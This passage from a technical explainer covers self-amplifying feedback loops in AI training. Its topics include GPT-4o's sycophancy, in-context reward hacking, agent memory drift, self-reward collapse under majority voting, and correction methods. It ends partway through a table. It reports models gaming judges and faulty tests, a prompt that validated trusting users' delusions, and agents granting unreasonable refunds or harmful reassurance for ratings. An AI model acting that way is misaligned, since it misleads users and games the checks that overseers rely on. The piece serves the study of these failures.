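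How much of one version's habits would have carried over to the next depends on where each update started. OpenAI starts each update from a base model, much like the restarted version of the invented example, where the loop soon levelled off. But some of its fine-tuning data was written by "existing models", which the company does not identify. If they included earlier versions of GPT-4o, their habits could have passed directly to the next version without any change in users' ratings.

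User approval also counted in favour of the launch, so the same bias could affect both training and the decision to release. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version gets the most approval optimises the proxy a second time, much like best-of-N selection. This removes an independent check and strengthens the effect of a biased rating, but it does not make the rating itself more biased.

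Han and colleagues at Meta similarly suggested using their reward model to block releases that users would like less. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier models. They recommended using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since by itself it would mostly measure a positive tone.

OpenAI has not published the evidence that could rule out a loop through earlier versions. The table lists four comparisons that would help.

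| Comparison | If the proxy error was fixed | If there was a self-amplifying loop |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same old replies with the thumbs-based reward from each update | Flattery leads by a similar margin each time | Its lead grows after more flattering versions |
| Repeat the April training with ratings from before GPT-4o became more flattering | The model flatters about as much | The model flatters less |
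| Show identical replies to users of more and less flattering versions, assigned at random | Both groups rate them alike | Users of the more flattering version prefer flattery more |
| Retrain the reward model with more ratings of candid replies | The preference for flattery stays | The preference shrinks, if missing data had enlarged it |

The company would also need to disclose how it weighted its reward signals, when users gave the ratings and which model versions wrote the rated replies. Repeating the update without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed to the flattery, but not whether earlier versions had influenced the ratings.

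## Can a feedback loop form without retraining the model?

A language model can adapt to feedback without any change to its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Its replies also depend on its *context*, the text it reads before it writes. After the model's first attempt, a program can add a score or comment on it to the context and ask for another attempt. The model can use that feedback to score higher. Repeating this optimises the output for the score, much as training would, and the model can exploit the same flaws in the score. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*.

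As with training, this is a self-amplifying loop only if the model's output changes its own later scores or records.

### The same model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled experiment with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Another copy of the same model acted as author and rewrote the essay. Both copies followed a written guide to grammar, depth, detail and style, and they repeated the process for five rounds.

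The researchers also hired 23 human annotators to grade the drafts by the same guide. Three people read each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did, and its scores stayed high in the last round, when the humans' scores fell. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores rose steadily. On the other three criteria, the humans saw no progress after the first rewrite or thought the later drafts were worse. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the humans' scores for its later drafts were rising.

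A second GPT-3.5 judge read each draft without the dialogue that had produced it, and its scores stayed close to the humans'. Pan and colleagues also varied how much history the author and the first judge saw. The gap between the first judge's scores and the humans' was clear when both models saw one earlier round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

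The researchers suggest that the author and the judge misread the guide in the same way because they are the same model, and that a shared history makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. If being the same model were the only cause, the proxy error would be fixed, and the author would only be finding drafts that the judge had always overrated. But the judge without the history was also the same model, and it broadly agreed with the humans, so the history must have raised the scores. The same draft scored higher after the dialogue that produced it than it did alone, which means the system's output had changed its own reward.

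The reason is less clear. A judge that can see its own advice might give credit for following it, but then the gap should have persisted when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. Each combination had only 23 essays, so a gap that wasn't statistically significant could still be real. The judge's scores also levelled off within five rounds, which suggests the loop soon reached its limit. The author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment can't show whether using different models would have helped.

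### Programs revised to pass faulty tests

In-context reward hacking can also occur when the feedback comes from outside the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, gave models 184 programming problems. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. For each problem, the researchers had swapped the expected outputs of two of these tests, so a correct program would fail both. They used a separate set of correct tests, hidden from the model, to measure whether the programs worked.

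| Model | Correct at first | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 26.7% | 25.0% |

A correct program fails only the swapped tests, so all the feedback it gets is false. GPT-5 often changed a working program to satisfy a swapped test, then changed it back when it failed a correct one. As a result, 71–75% of its programs were correct after odd-numbered revisions and 78–80% after even-numbered ones. Claude's errors tended to accumulate instead, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct.

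Errors can build up, as they did in one program meant to recognise prime numbers. Earlier feedback had led the model to treat 2 as not prime. When another false test listed 0 as prime, the model added a special rule for 0 and kept the mistake about 2. Most of the models, though, failed most often by starting to solve a different problem from the one in the instructions.

The swapped tests were wrong in the same way throughout, so the proxy's error was constant. The model's changes did affect which test it saw next, but for GPT-5 this had a stabilising effect, because the model received correct feedback again after it broke the program.

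How readily a model follows false feedback also depends on its training. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write and revise code using correct tests, the number of revisions that conformed to a false test rose from 229 to 855. When they included swapped tests in the training, the number fell to 85.

### Rewriting the prompt

Feedback can also change the system prompt, which applies to every conversation. In *prompt optimisation*, one model does the task and another reads its answers and scores, then rewrites the instructions to raise the scores. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, a method that keeps a pool of prompts, adds revisions that score better, and finally picks the prompt with the highest average score on separate examples. Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the prompts.

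One of the three tasks imitates training on user feedback. Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, such as streetlights that watch them, and notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The model earns reward for sensible behaviour with sceptical users, such as offering a more realistic explanation, but only for agreeing with trusting users.

The highest-scoring prompt instructed the model to identify which kind of user it was talking to, then validate trusting users' beliefs and correct sceptical users' beliefs. With this prompt, the model endorsed trusting users' delusions 92% of the time. The prompt scored 0.83 out of 1 on the flawed reward, but 0.46 when the researchers applied the sensible standard to everyone. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting in models trained on simulated ratings, but here the strategy was written in the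 prompt in plain English.

Biddulph and Carroll helped the optimising model find this strategy. They told it to look for ways to hack the reward, because the models had seemed to avoid suggesting any, and showed it answers from a version of Qwen trained by reinforcement learning. The result shows that a prompt can convey such a strategy, but not how often ordinary prompt optimisation would find one. The reward rules also never changed, so this was another fixed error in the proxy.

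A similar problem has appeared in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that filled a prompt with keywords that the judge scored highly, so that every explanation began with the same boilerplate. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives figures for what appears to be the same case. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

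The developers had also adjusted the judge, which matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set of examples they used to adjust it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set. If developers keep revising both the prompt and the judge, the two can end up with the same blind spots, as in the co-adaptation that Wang and colleagues describe.

Adding one line to a prompt can reverse a model's behaviour, so the length of a prompt doesn't limit how far it can move the model's outputs. Wahi contrasts this with best-of-N selection, which can move outputs only a limited distance from where they started. Measured by KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, that limit is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 when N is 16.

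### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Many AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools, keep notes on past tasks and look them up later. *TAME* (2026) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describe how this can go wrong. An agent saves the approaches that earned good feedback and reuses them in similar situations. If an approach got a high rating for a bad reason, each reuse can add another apparent success to its notes.

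In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

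The memory works somewhat like the urn in the model of police patrols, but a language model can react much faster. Suppose a memory starts with ten successful explanations and one successful refund, and the agent copies an entry at random each time. If refunds earn a high rating 90% of the time and explanations 60%, refunds would typically take a few thousand conversations to make up half of the memory. The simulated agent changed within ten rounds, probably because a language model can infer a general rule from a single example.

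The customers' liking for refunds was a fixed proxy error. If there was a self-amplifying part, it was in the agent's records, where one refund could lead to many more. A single run with ten test requests can't show whether the agent would have made the same discovery without that one memory. Repeating the run with the memory removed would help answer this.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. With these histories in memory, seven leading models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent, whose history showed that reassurance earned good ratings, suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without the histories, none of the models behaved this way. The test shows how strongly memory can influence an agent, but because the researchers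 wrote the histories, it doesn't show how often such memories would form.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect grows. They gave nine models memories that mixed correct and misleading information, then set three related tasks in a row and saved each response to memory. In one version, they also saved comments from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model.

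| Type of task | Saved user comments | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | No | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Giving advice | Yes | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Using tools | No | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Using tools | Yes | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The rise in unsafe tool use without user comments is probably not due to memory. Two of the models also did the tool tasks without memory, and their results worsened about as much, so the later tasks may have been harder. The effect of the comments is easier to isolate because it is the difference between two versions of the same task. From round 2 to round 3, this difference grew from 7 to 10 percentage points for advice and from 4 to 6 for tool use.

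A self-amplifying loop would produce that pattern, but two measurements are too few to establish one. The second set of comments could have added its own effect even if the effect of the first set was not growing. The simulated user also had the same preferences in every round.

Memory can increase sycophancy even without ratings. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents failed sycophancy tests 19.3% of the time without memory and about 37.5–44.9% of the time with stored information about the user. This suggests that memory can broadly affect sycophancy in some systems, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect in GPT-4o. But the results only compare agents with and without memory, so they don't show that sycophancy grows as memories accumulate.

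Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from indirect feedback. *AdaMem* (2026) tested an agent that learned rules about what to remember. When it had to infer a user's preferences from their questions and corrections, 46.1% of its substantial changes to the rules moved away from what the user wanted, and 37.1% moved closer. Direct instructions worked much better. A feedback loop can amplify such errors, but the errors alone don't create one.

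There is less evidence about agents that adapt to engagement or sales over many rounds. In one simulation in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents promoting products on a shared platform see their last engagement score and the most popular posts before writing each new post. They can therefore imitate whatever attracts attention without retraining, whereas El and Zou trained their models on audience approval. But the 64 simulated users in each round come from a fixed pool, so the audience doesn't adapt to the agents.

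### How these loops differ from training loops

A feedback loop can run much faster without retraining, because each round takes only as long as producing a reply and scoring it. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the task as prompt optimisation, even though prompt optimisation tries many prompts. Reinforcement learning did reach higher rewards on two of the three tasks.

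The effects are usually more local than when the model is retrained. A bad habit that forms in one conversation affects only that conversation, and clearing the context removes it. If the habit gets into a shared prompt, it can affect every user of a product. If it gets into an agent's memory, it can return whenever a similar task comes up.

Prompts are at least easy to inspect and replace. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the harmful instructions from their optimised prompts, reward hacking fell and performance by the sensible standard improved. OpenAI also edited the system prompt as its first response to GPT-4o's flattery.

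An agent that saves its own replies to memory may repeat a bad lesson in many later entries, so deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place.

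## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

In the essay experiment, the same model wrote and judged the essays, but its weights never changed. If a developer also trains the model on its own scores, each round of training changes how it judges answers as well as how it writes them. Developers have reason to try this because human ratings are expensive, and people may be unable to judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. The danger is that the model's scores need not match any judgment made outside the model.

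A *self-reward* is a training reward that a model produces for itself. In one common design, the model grades its own replies. In another, called a *majority-vote reward*, it answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward. This design suits subjects such as maths, where a program can easily check whether two answers are the same.

### A model that grades its own replies

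Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested self-grading on Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. After that, each round had four steps:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four replies to each prompt.
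3. The same model graded every reply three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades.
4. Training made the highest-graded reply to each prompt more likely and the lowest-graded one less likely.

The updated model then wrote and graded the replies for the next round. The paper reports three rounds, but only the last two used the model's own grades, since the first used just the initial examples.

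| Measure | Round 1 (initial examples only) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs of replies | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score for maths, coding and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Score for other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Length of replies, relative to round 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

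In early 2024, the final model's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 and one older version of GPT-4. The model also became a slightly better judge without any new examples of grading, which matters more for feedback loops. Yuan and colleagues call this "a kind of virtuous circle", in which a better judge trains a better author, which is also a better judge. They expected the improvement to level off eventually.

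The gains in maths and reasoning were small, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third rounds. The replies also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to score longer replies higher. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared replies to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, so GPT-4's preferences do not fully explain the results. The researchers left open whether reward hacking could occur.

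Even a judge with a constant preference for long replies would make them longer in every round, so the growing length doesn't show that the model was amplifying its own bias. Having the model from each round grade the same short and long replies would show whether that preference grew stronger.

### Paying for agreement

Developers who train a model on maths by reinforcement learning usually give a reward of 1 to an answer that matches a reference solution and 0 to any other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference solution with the answer the model itself gave most often, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, which attempted 16 problems 32 times each at every training step.

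At first, majority-vote training worked almost as well as training on the true answers. The researchers trained on three sets of problems and measured accuracy on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, its peak accuracy was about the same as with true answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps, at 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. As it fell, the self-reward jumped towards its maximum, and the KL divergence between the model and its original version also jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same "template" answer, almost regardless of the question. Longer training on one of the other two sets led to a similar collapse.

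The collapse makes sense given the reward. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 70% of its attempts and gets various wrong answers in the rest. The correct answer wins the vote, so the average reward is about 0.7. A model that solved every problem on every attempt would get 1, the highest possible reward. A model that answers 0 to every problem also gets 1, because its answers always agree, and this is much easier to learn.

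Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a case of this in Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model they trained on science problems. After 846 steps, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose had to be dissolved in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All of its sampled answers to each problem were 0, so every one earned the full reward.

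This model still wrote out its reasoning, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had replaced it with random text. Under majority voting, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training does not directly favor either keeping the reasoning or dropping it.

This kind of collapse differs from *model collapse*, in which each generation of a model learns to imitate text that earlier generations wrote and gradually loses the variety of human writing. Model collapse needs no reward, whereas under majority voting the model gives one answer to everything because training rewards agreement among its answers.

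### How a small lead grows

Majority voting creates a self-amplifying loop, because the reward for an answer depends on how often the model already gives it. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, A and B, and the model makes three attempts. If it chooses A with probability p, an attempt that gives A earns the reward unless both of the others give B, so its average reward is 1 − (1 − p)². The average reward for B is 1 − p². The difference is

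[1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] = 2p − 1

If the model chooses A 55% of the time, A earns 0.10 more than B on average. At 60%, it earns 0.20 more, and at 80%, 0.60 more. The answers haven't changed, so this case passes the test of scoring the same replies at different points in training.

The next table shows how the correct answer's share changes on two such problems. Each round adds the current difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, as in the earlier examples with an optimisation strength of 1. The last column shows what would happen if the difference stayed at its initial 0.10.

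| Round | Correct answer starts ahead | Correct answer starts behind | Starts ahead, fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 2 | 61% | 39% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | 62% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% | 65% |
| 5 | 81% | 19% | 67% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% | 69% |

Near an even split, each round multiplies the leader's margin by about 1.5, which is the loop gain. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that a share of exactly 50% is an unstable balance point, from which any small deviation grows. Whether this helps or harms depends on which answer starts ahead.

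With more attempts, the vote picks the leading answer more reliably. If the model makes 33 attempts and chooses A 55% of the time, A earns about 0.42 more reward than B. Once the leading answer wins almost every vote, the reward hardly changes, and training keeps pushing the model towards that answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

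In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the same answer wins every vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. They also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already favoured. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

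The same researchers compared five self-rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. When they rewarded the total probability of a reply, the model wrote very short replies, because every extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per word, it repeated itself, because repeated words are easy to predict.

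Shafayat and colleagues removed the loop by having the original model vote on every problem once and using those answers as fixed labels throughout training. Many of the labels were presumably wrong, but training was much more stable, and accuracy was similar to the best achieved with continually updated votes. This suggests that the collapse came from the changing reward and not simply from errors in the initial votes.

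### What the guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion, as it proves mathematically that repeated self-reward can overcome a poor start. In this setup, a reply's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. After each round, the updated model supplies the rewards for the next round.

Fu and colleagues define failure as the model giving its own most likely reply a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the share of prompts on which this happens after T rounds is at most

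1 ÷ (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

The number of samples per round is n. κ₀ depends on the starting model. It is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely reply, so it is larger when the model is less certain. The influence of κ₀ shrinks with every round. For example, if n is 10,000 and c is 0.01, each extra round divides the κ₀ term by about 3.3.

The proof depends on three main assumptions:

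- The ideal result of each update must be something the model can represent.
- The probability of the most likely reply must never fall below some minimum c, for any prompt in any round.
- The most likely reply must always lead the runner-up by at least γ, measured as a difference in log-probability.

The assumption about c is hard to satisfy for long replies. If the most likely reply has 200 words and the model gives each word a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.9²⁰⁰, or 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, the bound would be informative only with around a billion samples per round.

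This definition of success doesn't require correct answers. A model that always answers 0 with complete certainty would succeed on every prompt. The theorem shows that self-reward can make a hesitant model confident, which is consistent with the majority-voting experiments, where a model became confident and wrong. The theorem doesn't directly cover the model that Yuan and colleagues trained, because that model wrote out its grades instead of using its own probabilities as the reward.

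### When wrong votes cancel

A model that supplies its own reward can learn to solve problems it usually got wrong, which could not happen if training only made it surer of its existing answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

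They attribute this to training in batches. Each update combines the results from a whole batch of problems and changes weights that the model uses for all of them. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

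In an invented example, a correct label moves the model one unit east, towards better maths. A wrong label also moves it one unit east, but adds an error of two units north or south. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong, the batch moves the model 100 units east. If each error points north or south at random, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 2 × √30, or 11 units. If a shared rule makes them all point north, the total error is 60 units.

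| Problems in batch | Wrong labels | Angle off course, random errors | Angle off course, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 6° | 31° |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.6° | 31° |

A larger batch reduces the effect of random errors, because their total grows only with the square root of the number of problems. It doesn't help against shared errors, which grow as fast as the useful part of the update.

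Wilson and colleagues derive a general formula for the size of the sideways error relative to the correct update, R:

R² = ε × (s_e² ÷ s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] ÷ [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of a single error and a single correct update. ρ_e measures how closely the errors align with each other, and ρ_g does the same for the correct updates, from 0 for no overall alignment to 1 for perfect alignment. In the invented example, ρ_g is 1, and ρ_e is 0 for random errors and 1 for shared ones. If ρ_e is 0, R approaches zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong.

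To test this on a real model, the researchers flipped some of the rewards based on true answers, so that some correct attempts earned nothing and some incorrect ones earned a reward. They either chose the flips at random or followed a rule that penalised the longest correct attempts and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the estimated cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the correct one for a very large batch. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the resulting update points away from the correct direction.

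| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts, but the cosine between its update and the correct one was 0.997. Across five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within the margin of error. Flipping rewards at random did not change the update's direction either, though in theory flipping 30% of them makes the update 60% shorter on average. A separately trained reward model had a slightly lower cosine, 0.98, because it favoured certain kinds of reply on every problem. Estimated cosines above 1 are due to sampling error.

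Despite the match in direction, training with true answers improved accuracy more than training with majority voting. On 500 maths problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps with majority voting, and to 84.5% with true answers. Earlier in training, doubling the number of problems per batch did not clearly close the gap.

### How scattered errors become one answer

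*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how errors that are scattered at first can gain a common direction as training continues. It starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. A loop that ran separately on each problem would make the model certain of a different answer to each one. That would not explain why one answer comes to dominate across problems, or why this requires many problems.

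Some of a model's weights affect its answers to every problem in the same way, for example by making it slightly more likely to write 0. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the logarithm of the odds of plus on problem i is z_i. On average, z_i changes at the rate

(η/N) × F(z_i) + η × λ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the size of each training step, N is the number of problems and λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each one. With three attempts per problem, F is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus. The factor 2p − 1 is the difference in reward from the example with answers A and B.

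At the start, the model leans towards plus on half the problems and minus on the other half, so the average of F is zero. Suppose chance then gives the shared weights a slight push towards plus. If the model is still undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%, the push strengthens its preference where it leaned towards plus and weakens it where it leaned towards minus. The average of F becomes positive, which pushes the shared weights further towards plus. Once the model is more certain than that, the same push dies away.

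The outcome depends on whether the model makes up its mind about individual problems before the shared push grows large. With more problems, each one comes up less often and takes longer to settle, while the shared weights receive a push at every step. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of problems, which in Ding's simulations was about

2.6 ÷ (λ² × G)

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, the critical number is about 500. The value of λ is invented, so the closeness to the 512 problems of He and colleagues means nothing. Halving λ would raise the critical number to about 2,000.

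Ding also tested the idea in a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and putting it back caused the collapse again. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs, based on the network's initial state, were right no more often than predicting a collapse every time.

This can reconcile most of the findings. Early in training, wrong votes push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, so it improves almost as if it had the true answers. But a shared preference for one answer can still grow with each training step until it outweighs what the model learns from individual problems. By then, the errors are fully systematic, because every wrong label is the same answer.

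The experiments by Wilson and colleagues probably ended too early to show this. Their model saw 6,656 problems in 26 steps, about as many as the model of Shafayat and colleagues had seen when its accuracy began to peak, but it received only 52 weight updates, compared with 400 or more for the other model. There were already slight signs of a shared error, because between steps 3 and 11 the errors accumulated somewhat faster than they would have if their directions had been unrelated. Wilson and colleagues also mention a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's output after step 15, but they did not analyse it.

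The result also depends on the starting model. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with specialised maths training improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its self-reward rose. Majority voting did help the base version of that model after the researchers gave it extra training on maths texts and detailed worked solutions. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) recommends checking any gain from self-reward on several models. Its theory doesn't cover models that grade their own replies, so the explanation for majority voting may not apply to the design that Yuan and colleagues tested.

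### Stopping before the collapse

The self-reward keeps rising as accuracy falls, so it can't show when to stop training, but a small set of problems with known answers can. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the separate competition problems, so stopping at that peak kept most of the gain.

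This method, called *early stopping*, doesn't weaken the loop or correct any wrong votes. It also depends on the labelled problems resembling the ones that matter. A model might still be improving at maths after it has begun to give the same answer to every chemistry question, and a test set with only maths problems would not reveal that.

When the researchers trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse came much later, and accuracy reached about the same level as when they trained on the whole set with true answers. They could pick out these problems without knowing the answers by choosing the ones on which the original model's answers agreed most often. The delay fits Ding's theory both because there were fewer problems and because the model's confidence on them was higher from the start.

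A model trained on very few problems may not collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model directly on a test of 30 competition problems, without using the answers. It soon settled on one answer to each problem. When all 32 attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them and the model stops changing. Its accuracy stayed high but stopped improving.

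Fixed labels from the original model prevent the loop that fresh votes sustain, but the labels aren't updated, so they become less useful as the model improves. Wilson and colleagues compared fixed labels with fresh votes at step 20 of their run. The two were almost equally accurate, with the right majority answer on 33% of problems for the fixed labels and 35% for the fresh votes. Yet the fixed labels moved the model only 63% as far in the correct direction as true answers would have, while fresh votes moved it 98% as far.

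## How can self-amplifying feedback be damped?

Weakening any step in a feedback loop weakens the whole loop. For the invented assistant that the company retrains from the original model each time, a 10-point rise in agreement adds 0.1 to the reward gap between agreeing replies and corrections, and that extra 0.1 raises agreement by about 2.4 points in the next round. The loop gain is the product of these two effects, about 0.24, so halving either effect would halve the gain.

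Engineers can change how they measure people's reactions, how they turn those reactions into a reward, how far each update moves the model, which data they train on, and how much the system changes its users. Some remedies correct a constant error in the proxy but leave the loop as strong as before, while others weaken the loop without correcting the error.

### Correcting for what people saw

The simplest way to break a recommender's loop is to pick items at random, since its choices then no longer depend on earlier reactions. But Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, point out that this would make the recommendations unacceptably bad. A cheaper method is to randomise a little and correct the records for the rest. This method, *inverse propensity weighting*, estimates how many clicks an item would have earned if everyone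 had seen it:

estimated clicks = sum of 1 ÷ p over all the clicks it received

where p is the probability that the system would show the item on that occasion.

Suppose a user would click on 20% of cookery videos and 20% of football videos. The recommender shows one video on each of 100 pages, choosing cookery with a probability of 90% and football with a probability of 10%. It collects about 18 clicks on cookery and two on football. Each cookery click counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and each football click as 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. Both totals come to about 20, which correctly shows that the user likes them equally.

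The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off because it depends on a few heavily weighted clicks. The typical error is about 4 for cookery and 14 for football. There is a 13% chance that the user never clicks on football in the 100 pages, which would make the football estimate zero. Engineers can limit the error by *clipping*, which replaces very small probabilities with a minimum. A minimum of 0.2 would halve football's typical error to 7, but it would also halve its average estimate to 10. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the recommender never shows football, because there are no clicks to weight.

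In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) applied the method to a search engine for scientific articles. Here p is the probability that a user looks at a result, which is lower for results further down the page. To estimate p, they spent seven days swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The lowest positions got about 12% as much attention as the top one. They then trained a ranking system on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days, and it beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

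In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a system that ignored position did better than the weighted system when clicks were scarce. With more data it hardly improved, while the weighted system approached the accuracy of one trained on complete expert judgements. Overestimating the small probabilities did little harm, but underestimating them could do much more because it gave a few clicks enormous weight.

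The live test involved only one round of training. Krauth and colleagues extend the method to a recommender that retrains repeatedly, recalculating the weights each round from its latest estimates of users' tastes. Many recommenders never show a person the same film twice, so p is zero for every film already seen. The researchers fill these gaps with reactions from other rounds. The basic version of their method assumes that tastes stay the same. In their simulations, the method improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

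Weighting removes exposure bias, much as Ensign and colleagues' filter does for police records, but it doesn't show whether a click is a good sign of usefulness. A misleading headline that attracts clicks in every position will still look useful after the correction.

### Asking for ratings later

A rating given at the end of a conversation partly measures what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the user has learned the outcome. Because waiting for real outcomes can be slow or dangerous, they use a language model to simulate what the user does next and what follows from it.

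They tested this on a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, which the customer could discover only by asking. During training, another language model played the customer and rated the assistant. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the quality of customers' decisions fell, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Then 200 real people tried the trained assistants. A decision scored −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

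| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
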